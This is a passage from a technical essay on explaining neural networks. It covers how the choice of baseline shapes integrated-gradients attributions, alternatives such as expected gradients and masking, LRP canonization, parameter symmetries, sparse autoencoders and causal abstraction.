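| Average map for 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| Map for 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025, by 0.3 °C? | Nothing strongly, not even the El Niño pattern |

A scientist who wants to know where the world has warmed needs the second baseline. The first mostly highlights sunlight and the greenhouse effect, which keep the planet above freezing. The choice of method mattered much less than the choice of baseline, since IG and a Shapley-based method gave almost identical results from the same baseline.

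Sarpong and Commey say dependence on the baseline does count as a failure if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present an attribution as the only correct one when it depends on a choice they made.

### Rankings that no longer stand alone

The temperature model $f(C, H) = 0.5\,C + H$ shows what this means for the test of meaningful statements. The input is again 2 °C and $H = 4$, so the output is 5. IG and baseline Shapley both give the attributions in the table.

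| Baseline | Output at the baseline | $C$ | $H$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C, $H = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| −10 °C, $H = 0$ | −5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 °C, $H = 4$ | 9 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| −8 °C, $H = 4$ | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The claim "$H$ contributed more than $C$" is true for the first baseline but false for the second, and "The temperature raised the output" is true for the first but false for the third. Naming the baseline fixes both claims, just as naming a lump of metal fixed the claim about the sun's mass. The first claim becomes "Compared with a day at 0 °C and $H = 0$, $H$ contributed more than $C$."

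On this view, "feature A is the most important" has no definite meaning unless the baseline is stated. A doctor who hears that blood pressure mattered most for a patient's risk score has to ask whether the patient is being compared with a healthy person or with the average patient on the ward. Two hospitals that use different baselines can't compare their feature rankings, even if they run the same model.

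In a linear model, the difference between a feature's attributions at two inputs doesn't depend on the baseline. For example, the temperature's attribution on one day minus its attribution on another is half the difference between the two temperatures, because the baseline cancels in the subtraction, like the zero point of an interval scale. This doesn't hold in general. For $f = x_1 x_2$, moving the input from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the IG attribution of $x_1$ by ½ if the baseline is (0, 0), but by 1 if it is (0, 1).

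A more serious worry is that people can choose the question to get the answer they want. In the last row of the table, $H$ gets no credit because the baseline has the same $H$ as the input. Similarly, a lender who does not want to show that age counted against an applicant can compare the applicant with someone of the same age, which gives an attribution that is correct but useless to the applicant. Defenders of the contrastive view can only reply that the lender answered a question nobody had asked, so they need to say who sets the question. Higgs and colleagues want the scientific question to fix the baseline, which works for a research group but not for a dispute between a lender and an applicant. The rival proposals are attractive partly because they try to make the choice once for everybody.

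### One neutral baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted people to be able to read an attribution without thinking about the baseline. They recommended a baseline that carries no signal and at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recognizer. The difference $f(x) - f(x')$ is then close to $f(x)$, so nearly the whole score is attributed to what is in the picture. This works well when it is obvious what the absence of signal means. For example, most people would understand "Why does the network label this picture a dog?" as a comparison with a picture that shows nothing.

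Requiring an output near zero doesn't single out a baseline, though. The first and last baselines in the table above both have an output of exactly 0, but $H$ gets most of the credit with one and none with the other. The choice therefore also depends on what counts as a feature's absence, and many features can't be absent. A room always has a temperature, for example. Even in pictures, black is a colour as well as an absence, so the black pixels of a black dog get no credit with a black baseline.

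Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, look for neutrality in the output instead, following Tan's idea of maximum entropy. Their reference is the prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the image and changes it in small steps, so that the model's predictions move towards this reference along a shortest path in the space of probability distributions. It adds up the gradients of the class score along the way. Users therefore don't have to choose an input that represents "no information", whether the data is images, sound or text.

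But many inputs may give an even prediction, and the method uses whichever one its steps reach. It may also stop short of an even prediction, in which case the attributions add up to the difference from the input it did reach. As with Tan's search, a change of units can alter the route. A model that predicts a temperature has no class probabilities to equalise. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that the reference could instead be an input that the network assigns to a chosen rival class, or one that gives a tie between two classes. The question would then be why the network predicts a wolf rather than a husky, which is the contrastive view again.

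### An average over many baselines

Another response is to stop looking for a single state. As Martino and Tschiatschek recount, Sturmfels and colleagues argued in 2020 that each baseline expresses a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing, which is a reason to use a distribution of baselines. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this by averaging IG over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

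$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\text{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over $D$. The black dog now gets credit, because most of the pictures it is compared with are not black in the same places. The result also doesn't depend on a single odd reference picture. Unlike in the usual cases, comparing with the average answers a question people often have.

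The choice of a baseline becomes the choice of a population to compare against. Comparing a patient with all patients answers a different question from comparing the same patient with healthy people, and the method does not determine which comparison to use. Particle physicists found that averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros, but they knew which events counted as background.

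Averaging can also hide how the attributions differ between baselines. Suppose half the baselines are days at −10 °C and half are days at 10 °C, all with $H = 0$. The temperature's attribution is 6 for the cold days and −4 for the warm ones, so the average is 1, the same as for a baseline of 0 °C. The average doesn't show that the temperature raised the output compared with the cold days and lowered it compared with the warm ones.

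Using a real baseline doesn't guarantee realistic comparisons either. IG collects gradients along the straight line between the baseline and the input, and the midpoint between a photograph of a dog and one of a car is an unrealistic blend of the two.

### A state the model learned to read as absence

To measure what a word contributes, one has to remove it, usually by replacing it with a vector of zeros or a random word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a language model has rarely or never been trained on such inputs, so the change in its output may reflect how it extrapolates rather than what the word contributed.

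Their answer is to train the model on absence. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. In training, a program replaces randomly chosen words with a mask token and the model learns to restore them. The share of masked words varies from none to all, so the model learns to deal with missing words in any combination. The score of word $i$ for an output word $y$ is then

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

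where $\ell_y$ is the logit of $y$ and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked. Unlike IG, this compares two whole texts and needs no points in between.

This is the only one of the three responses that gives the model a defined way to handle a missing feature. It answers the complaint about unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't make the mask neutral. A mask means that the position holds some unknown word, which differs from there being no word. If the model can predict the word from its neighbours, masking it changes little. In "Paris, the capital of France", "France" may get almost no credit even if the model relied on it when it was visible. A perfectly trained model would in effect average over the words that could fill the position, much as conditional Shapley values average over real cases.

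The method also needs a model trained with masks, which ordinary next-word training doesn't usually include. Developers can add masks during fine-tuning, but Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees. Steerling-8B, which also has to route its predictions through human-readable concepts, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

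### Why completeness cannot choose

Completeness might seem to offer a way to decide, but it can hold for any baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the short proof. Along any path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, the chain rule turns the sum of the attributions into the total change in the output:

$$\sum_i A_i = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t))\,dt = f(x) - f(x')$$

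The proof works for any baseline $x'$, as long as the function is smooth enough for the integral. A black image, an average picture and a picture of a car all give complete attributions. Expected gradients are also complete, because an average of complete attributions is complete. The mask scores above are not, because two words that carry the same information can each get zero. But masking the words in every possible order and averaging the changes, as baseline Shapley does, would give complete scores.

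Fixing the total doesn't help either, as the two temperature baselines with an output of 0 showed. Completeness is useful for catching arithmetic errors, such as an integral computed with too few steps, but not for deciding which comparison to make.

### Three baselines for the same photographs

If the axioms don't determine which baseline to use, experiments might help. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three baselines for the image classifier ResNet18, using 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The baselines were an image of zeros, an image filled with the average value of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the photograph.

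They scored the attributions with DiffID, which combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels to an emptied image, highest attributions first, and tracks the network's confidence in its prediction. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in the same order. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early in the first test and falls early in the second. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. In the paper's main comparison, IG with a zero baseline scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, which gives a DiffID of 0.159.

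The baseline comparison covered IG, Guided IG (which uses an adaptive path), and the paper's own method, Spectral IG. Spectral IG's path adds the broad structures of the photograph first and the fine detail last.

| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

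The zero baseline, a default in many programs, was the worst of the three for IG, the most common method. Replacing the zeros with a blurred copy almost doubled IG's score. But no baseline was best for all three methods. The path mattered at least as much as the baseline, since Spectral IG scored higher with its worst baseline than IG did with its best.

Kim and colleagues treat a small range of scores as a sign of robustness. This inference fails on the contrastive view, under which attributions should change with the baseline. The range also doesn't measure how much the attributions changed, because two very different heatmaps can get the same score.

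DiffID can't settle which baseline is right, because it has baselines of its own. As Sarpong and Commey note, the insertion result depends on the starting image, and the deletion result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. DiffID's scores show which attributions best predict the effects of these particular replacements. They are a good reason to avoid a zero baseline with IG only if one wants to know about those effects.

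### A baseline that the system never visits

The experiment by Higgs and colleagues shows how a baseline can be introduced without anyone choosing it. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos given by three equations for a simplified flow of heated fluid. The system's state is three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It circles within one of two lobes, shaped like butterfly wings, and switches between them at irregular intervals.

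Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its baseline. In the system's own coordinates, zero is an equilibrium that lies away from both lobes and that the system never visits, so an explanation of a forecast would describe how today differs from a state that never occurs. With standardized inputs, the baseline is the average state, which is more sensible. But the average may not be a state that can occur either, and whoever standardized the data probably wasn't thinking about explanations.

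Near the crossing between the lobes, tiny changes in $x$ and $y$ determine which lobe comes next, so the gradient is at its largest. But gradient times input gives $x$ and $y$ little credit there, because both are close to zero.

Higgs and colleagues also computed, from the equations alone, what each formula should give. The three resulting references were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the state, and the gradient accumulated along a path from a baseline. They compared these with the network's attributions at 500 states. The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same kind of method, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another kind. These figures exclude one LRP rule that discards negative contributions.

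The methods therefore disagreed mostly because they measured different things, not because some of them measured badly. This supports the contrastive view, but the kinds of method differ in their formulas as well as their baselines, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement the baseline alone would cause.

### Zero baselines in language models

In language models, a baseline of zeros can also skew IG's attributions toward the start of the prompt. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, applied IG to LLaMA-3.2 with a prompt about a person's politics. IG gave most of the influence to the first words of the prompt, while a gradient-based method traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia".

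They then looked at the gradients along IG's path. About 1% of the way from the zeros to the actual text, the input is almost empty and unlike anything in the training data. Transformers tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few positions regardless of what is there, an effect called an attention sink, and near the baseline this effect was dominant. The gradients were also large there, so this part of the path contributed most of the sum. This explains one prompt convincingly, but the paper offers it only as a likely cause of IG's weaker results elsewhere.

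Those results come from a test on six models with 1,000 passages per task. The test removes the 5, 10 or 20% of words with the most influence and measures how far the log-probability of the correct next word falls, so a more negative score is better. The main version replaces the removed words with zeros, and a second version replaces them with a padding token, which is normally used to fill out short texts.

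| Model and task | Method | Zeros | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word of a story | IG | −0.69 | −0.77 |
| | Gradient times input | −1.12 | −1.32 |
| Gemma-3 1B, last word of a story | IG | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| | Gradient times input | −1.56 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | IG | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| | Gradient times input | −1.17 | −0.43 |

On LLaMA, IG did worse in both versions than gradient times input, which takes much less compute, as the attention-sink account predicts. On the smaller Gemma model, the large gap between the two methods vanished when the padding token replaced the zeros. On the larger Gemma model, IG had the best score of all six methods in the main version of the translation test but fell to the level of gradient times input in the second. A claim that one method is more faithful than another on Gemma must therefore also specify the baseline used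 in the test.

### What to report with an attribution

Higgs and colleagues ask researchers to report the baseline with every attribution. A useful report describes the baseline as a state of the world, such as "a day at 0 °C", because "zeros" can mean black, grey or the average patient depending on the preprocessing. If the baseline is a distribution, readers need to know which population it comes from, and if it is a mask, whether the model was trained on masked inputs.

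Sarpong and Commey trace the assumptions behind attribution methods to five choices: the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path, the set of altered inputs that a method tries, and the quantity that a method such as LRP passes back through the layers. Few methods involve all five, but IG always needs both a baseline and a path.

Researchers should also report the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, because the attributions add up to the difference between them. In the climate example, a reader who knows that 2022 and 2025 differ by only 0.3 °C won't be surprised that the attributions are small. For the temperature model, a full statement could read: "The model's output is 5, compared with 0 for a day at 0 °C with $H = 0$. Integrated gradients along a straight line attributes 1 point of the difference to the temperature and 4 to $H$." Researchers who also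 cite a benchmark score for their method should say what the benchmark puts in place of the features it removes.

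## The view that the mechanism should matter, up to its symmetries

One program can add two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, and another by carrying digits. Both may always give the right answer, but anyone who asks how they work wants to know which method each one uses. The fourth view holds that an explanation of a neural network should preserve this difference, and that implementation invariance is therefore too strict.

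### A lookup table and a shared rule

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two models of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again at 0 after $p - 1$. For each pair of numbers, a model gives probabilities for the $p$ possible sums. The first model stores a separate list of $p$ logits for each of the $p^2$ pairs. The second stores a single list and shifts it to fit the pair. Both give exactly the same probabilities, but editing one list in the first model changes the probabilities for only one pair, while editing the shared list in the second changes them for every pair.

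Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small edits can change the predictions. A list of $p$ logits allows $p - 1$ of them, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities alone. The counts are therefore

$$\text{lookup table: } p^2(p-1), \qquad \text{shared rule: } p-1$$

For $p = 5$ the two counts are 100 and 4. Lžičař also got 100 from a single trained network when any change to its weights was allowed, and 4 after keeping only the changes that fit a shared rule. Networks with random weights gave the same counts. The counts therefore describe a proposed mechanism, and other evidence is needed to show that a network uses it.

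Behaviour alone can't provide that evidence. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two networks that have the same input–output law at a chosen delay. One has four noisy units with feedback, and the other is a chain of units without feedback. φ, a measure of how far a system works as an integrated whole, is 0.28 bits for the first and 0 for the second. Someone who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay gets no evidence about which network it is, however many trials they run, so they have to record from units inside it.

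Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness so that the mechanism matters. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A lookup table would be a behaviourally faithful account of a network that uses the shared rule, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

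Sundararajan and colleagues defended implementation invariance as protection against "unimportant aspects of the models", so the dispute is over whether the mechanism is unimportant. The answer seems to depend on what kind of explanation people want. People who want to know how the network computes are asking about the mechanism. An attribution, however, has only one number per input feature. Even if an attribution method gives different numbers for the network that stores a table and the one that uses a shared rule, nobody could tell from them which network stores the table. The argument is therefore stronger for explanations of a network's internal parts than for attributions.

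Explaining the mechanism can also mislead scientists who use a model to learn about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) considers two hypothetical models that both track a phenomenon perfectly, but only one shares the phenomenon's structure. Faithful explanations of the two models describe different structures, and a scientist who attributes the wrong one to the phenomenon ends up with a false belief.

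### LRP and canonization

LRP's results depend on how an engineer arranges the layers, but its defenders think this is worth accepting. *AttnLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to transformers, argues that gradient times input is fast but has noisy gradients and low faithfulness, whereas LRP users can write new rules for new kinds of layers.

But even people who care about the mechanism don't want every detail of the layers to count. The standard example is batch normalization, whose fixed shift and scale after training have the form

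$$\text{BN}(z) = s\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are a stored mean and variance, $s$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the layer below computes $z = w^T x + b$, an engineer can merge the two into one layer with

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + \beta$$

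A small example shows how the merge can affect LRP. Let $z = x_1 - x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, so $z = -2$, and suppose the normalization layer multiplies by −1, so the output is 2. One common LRP rule passes relevance only to inputs that contribute positively. The normalization layer passes the full relevance of 2 back to $z$. Only $x_1$ contributes positively to $z$, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 0. After the merge, the single layer computes $x_2 - x_1$, and the same rule gives all the relevance to $x_2$. The merged version gives the sensible result, since raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

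Restructuring a network in this way before explaining it is called canonization. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, merged normalization layers for LRP. Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022), in *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization*, measured a benefit for two image classifiers. They present canonization as a way to take advantage of LRP's dependence on the implementation. Among networks that compute the same function, the engineer picks one whose layers suit the established rules.

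Pahde and colleagues extended the practice to networks with more complicated connections. In DenseNets, a ReLU sits between the normalization layer and the next layer of weights, so they first swapped the order of the normalization and the ReLU, and the ReLU then needs a different threshold. To test the effect, they blurred regions of photographs in order of relevance and measured how much the class score fell. A higher number in the table means a larger drop. Excitation backprop is equivalent to LRP with the positive-only rule from the example.

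| Network | Excitation backprop, before → after | LRP with α2β1 rules | LRP with ε+ rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Canonization helped DenseNet-121 a lot, made no difference to ResNet-18 on this measure, and in one case made the explanations clearly worse. The scores alone therefore give it mixed support. A better reason to merge the layers is that batch normalization is meant to stabilize training, and the trained network computes the same function whether or not the scaling is stored separately.

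Anyone who canonizes a network has accepted part of implementation invariance, because they want at least some rewrites of the network to leave the explanation unchanged, and they then have to decide which ones.

### Changes of weights that leave the mechanism alone

The fourth view needs its own list of what measurement theory calls admissible transformations. The natural candidates are the symmetries of the architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these. A symmetry in the strictest sense is a transformation of the weights that preserves the network's output for every input and every setting of the weights. This excludes transformations that preserve the output only for particular weights.

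| Where | Change | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | Reorder the neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights | The next layer adds up the same products in another order |
| ReLU neuron | Multiply the incoming weights and bias by $c > 0$ and divide the outgoing weights by $c$ | $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ |
| Tanh neuron | Reverse the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ |
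| Attention head | Change the basis of the queries and make the opposite change to the keys | Only the product of query and key matters |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotate the stream and adjust every layer that reads from it or writes to it | Rotation preserves length |

The last two need some explanation. An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information between words. It computes a query vector $q$ for one word and a key vector $k$ for another, and the product $q^T k$ determines how much the first word draws on the second. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $q$ by $(A^{-1})^T q$ and $k$ by $Ak$ gives

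$$\big((A^{-1})^T q\big)^T (A k) = q^T A^{-1} A\, k = q^T k$$

An engineer can build both changes into the weights. The same method works for the matrices that carry information out of the head. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the word's position, and in those models $A$ has to commute with the rotations.

The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its result. Before a layer reads the stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which scales the vector $x$ to a standard length. With $d$ entries,

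$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(Rx) = R\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

for every rotation $R$, because $Rx$ is as long as $x$. Each layer that reads the stream can undo the rotation with its weights, and each layer that writes to it can apply the rotation. In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and one has to merge these factors into the next weights first, which is another case of canonization. An older variant, layer normalization, subtracts the average of the entries, so it allows only the rotations that preserve this average.

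None of these symmetries moves a constant from one side of a ReLU to the other. The two small networks on which LRP and DeepLIFT violated implementation invariance differ by such a move, so the fourth view permits different attributions for them.

However, the symmetries rule out some LRP rules. When both inputs are positive, the positive-only rule gives the credit for $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ to $x_1$, but gives it to $x_2$ if the same neuron is written as $-\tanh(x_2 - x_1)$. If a rule instead divides relevance in proportion to activation times weight, flipping the signs of the weights doesn't change each input's share.

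### One neuron written in two ways

Consider two networks with a single ReLU neuron:

$$y = 3\,\text{ReLU}(2x), \qquad y = 0.3\,\text{ReLU}(20x)$$

Rescaling the first with $c = 10$ gives the second. Both output 6 at $x = 1$, but most of the numbers a researcher might read off the neuron differ.

| At $x = 1$ | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient of $y$ for the first weight | 3 | 0.3 |
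| Gradient of $y$ for the second weight | 2 | 20 |
| Contribution (activation × second weight) | 6 | 6 |

If the rescaling is admissible, Suppes's test sorts statements about the neuron as follows.

| Statement | Meaningful? |
|---|---|
| "The activation is 2" | No, it is 20 in the second version |
| "The neuron is active at $x = 1$" | Yes, a positive factor keeps positive numbers positive |
| "The activation is twice as large at $x = 2$ as at $x = 1$" | Yes, the factor cancels |
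| "This neuron is more active than that one" | No, either neuron can be rescaled separately |
| "The output is more sensitive to the first weight than to the second" | No, the order reverses |
| "One more unit of activation adds 3 to the output" | No, it adds 0.3 in the second version |
| "Ten percent more activation adds 0.6 to the output" | Yes |
| "The neuron contributes 6, compared with being off" | Yes |

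The activation of a ReLU neuron is therefore on a ratio scale, like a length, but each neuron has its own unit, so it is not meaningful to ask which of two neurons has the larger raw activation. For a tanh neuron only the sign is arbitrary, so it is meaningful to say that the activation has size 0.8, but not that it is positive. Because neurons can also be reordered, "neuron 7" must be identified by its connections or its behaviour.

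An axiom that rules out effects from changes elsewhere in the network does not make a neuron's measured influence invariant to rescaling. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) requires a neuron's influence to stay the same however the rest of the network is divided into parts, and derives a measure that averages gradients. This measure satisfies the axiom, but in the example it would still fall from 3 to 0.3, because rescaling changes the neuron itself.

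### Privileged bases

Researchers who study mechanisms want to know where in a network to look for a concept, such as the tense of a verb. The network's symmetries limit which answers are meaningful. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a ReLU layer generally changes what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). The architecture thus makes the individual neurons the layer's natural coordinates, which are called a privileged basis.

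The residual stream under RMSNorm has no privileged basis. The claim "Coordinate 12 encodes tense" may be true of one set of weights and false of a rotated copy with the same outputs. One can still claim that the stream encodes tense along some direction, if that direction rotates with the stream.

Training may nevertheless favour individual coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that the evidence that networks use neurons as their basis is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations in single neurons. They contrast this hypothesis with two weaker ones, that concepts lie in linear subspaces, which need not line up with any neuron, and that concepts lie along arbitrary curved surfaces.

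Engineers can also create a preferred direction on purpose. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, counted 580,608 independent rotations within the attention heads of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained versions of the model with fixed vectors added to the queries and values. In these versions, rotating only the trained weights changes the outputs, because the added vectors don't rotate with them. If $b_Q$ is the average vector added to the queries, it multiplies the attention weight of a word with key $k$ by about $e^{k \cdot b_Q}$, and in some heads this amplified whole classes of words.

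Rotating the added vectors along with the weights would still leave the outputs unchanged, but it would leave $k \cdot b_Q$ unchanged too. The added vector $b_Q$ gives the researcher something to measure the keys against, as the freezing point does for temperatures.

### What different models must have in common

The symmetries relate different files for one architecture. Two separately designed models with the same outputs may have nothing in common inside, except near the end. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a result about the last hidden layer of such models. Let $h(x)$ be the first model's final hidden vector, with $d$ entries, and let the matrix $\Lambda$ turn it into logits. Let $h_*$ and $\Lambda_*$ be the same for the second model, also with $d$ entries. Suppose that

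$$\Lambda_*\, h_*(x) = \Lambda\, h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

If both matrices have rank $d$ and the vectors $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, then $h_*(x) = M h(x)$ for a unique invertible matrix $M$. Since $\Lambda_*$ has rank $d$, $h_*(x)$ is a linear function of the logits, which are a linear function of $h(x)$. $M$ is invertible because $\Lambda$ also has rank $d$ and the vectors $h(x)$ span the space. If the last layers also have biases, the relation becomes an invertible affine map, $h_*(x) = M h(x) + b$.

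This is like a uniqueness theorem in measurement theory, because it gives the admissible transformations of the final layer. Researchers often test whether a layer encodes some property by using a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations. "A linear probe can detect the property" has the same truth value for both models, but a statement about a single coordinate, or about the angle between two concepts' directions, may be true of one model and false of the other. Lee and Kondor prove that, among probe families with a limited number of free parameters, only the polynomials up to some degree remain unchanged under all affine maps. Linear probes are the simplest useful case. They also transferred safety monitors from the model Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples for Mistral-7B.

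We can learn little about the mechanism from the theorem, though. A lookup table and a shared rule that give the same logits can have matching final layers even if everything before those layers is different. Lee and Kondor extend the theorem to models that agree only approximately, but the match gets looser if small differences in the logits can correspond to large differences in the hidden vectors.

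Many researchers hope that sparse autoencoders can explain earlier layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The directions it learns often correspond to recognizable concepts. If every sparse autoencoder found the same list, that list would be a natural set of units for describing the mechanism.

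In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so its original set of features was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

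To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the 49,152 features of another autoencoder. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. They suspect that the training method produces these composite features. It rewards using few features at once, so one feature for "blue square" scores better than two for "blue" and "square".

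The claim "the model has an Einstein feature" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the autoencoder and its size, just as a feature ranking is incomplete without a baseline. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose the autoencoder size that suits their task.

### When two mechanisms are the same

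The symmetries relate weights within one architecture, but researchers also want to say that a network carries out a certain algorithm, or that two different networks carry out the same one. Both claims require translating the network's internal states into steps of the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) requires this translation to respect interventions. This means that changing an internal state must have the effect that changing the corresponding step would have in the algorithm.

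One of their examples shows why this may not be enough. A circuit receives four bits. It checks whether the first two are equal, then whether the last two are equal, and finally whether the two answers agree. A second circuit checks the first two bits and then computes the final answer directly from all four. The first and final answers together determine whether the last two bits are equal, so a one-to-one translation turns the internal states of either circuit into those of the other. If all such translations are allowed, the two circuits have the same mechanism, so anyone who thinks the mechanisms differ has to restrict the translations.

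Sutter and colleagues prove that if translations may be arbitrarily complicated, one can match any neural network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, such as that different inputs never lead to the same hidden activations. They confirmed this using language models with random weights and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right completion is "Mary". With a flexible enough translation, interventions on these untrained models had the predicted effect 100% of the time. Linear translations avoid this problem, but they point out that some concepts seem to be encoded nonlinearly, and they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

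The set of admissible transformations is too small if it contains only the identity, because renumbering the neurons would then count as changing the mechanism. It is too large if it contains every one-to-one map, since nearly any network would then count as using nearly any algorithm.

Interventions are informative when researchers fix the allowed changes in advance. Lžičař used small transformers whose mechanism was known because a compiler had built them from a program, and tried to predict how the logits change when one step of the program is removed. With the right pair of internal directions, the relative error on new sequences was practically zero, while the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058. But when Lžičař let the two directions in each pair mix freely, the right pair's advantage disappeared for three of the four steps.

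Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare two networks without describing either one's algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then check whether a variant's hidden activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other network. If this comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks, their congruity score is close to 1.

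Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with John and Mary, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently. However, two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

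The method measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. Two networks that carry out the same steps but encode the intermediate results in nonlinearly related ways could therefore appear different.

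## The view that the task or the user decides which invariances hold

Researchers who compare mechanisms have to decide how much a mechanism can change before it counts as a different one, because the network itself does not settle this. On the fifth view, the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. Some supporters focus on the task. If moving a shirt within a picture does not change how the picture should be classified, a good classifier ignores the move, and an explanation should treat the two pictures alike. Other supporters focus on what the person reading the explanation can follow.

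### Explanations that inherit the model's symmetries

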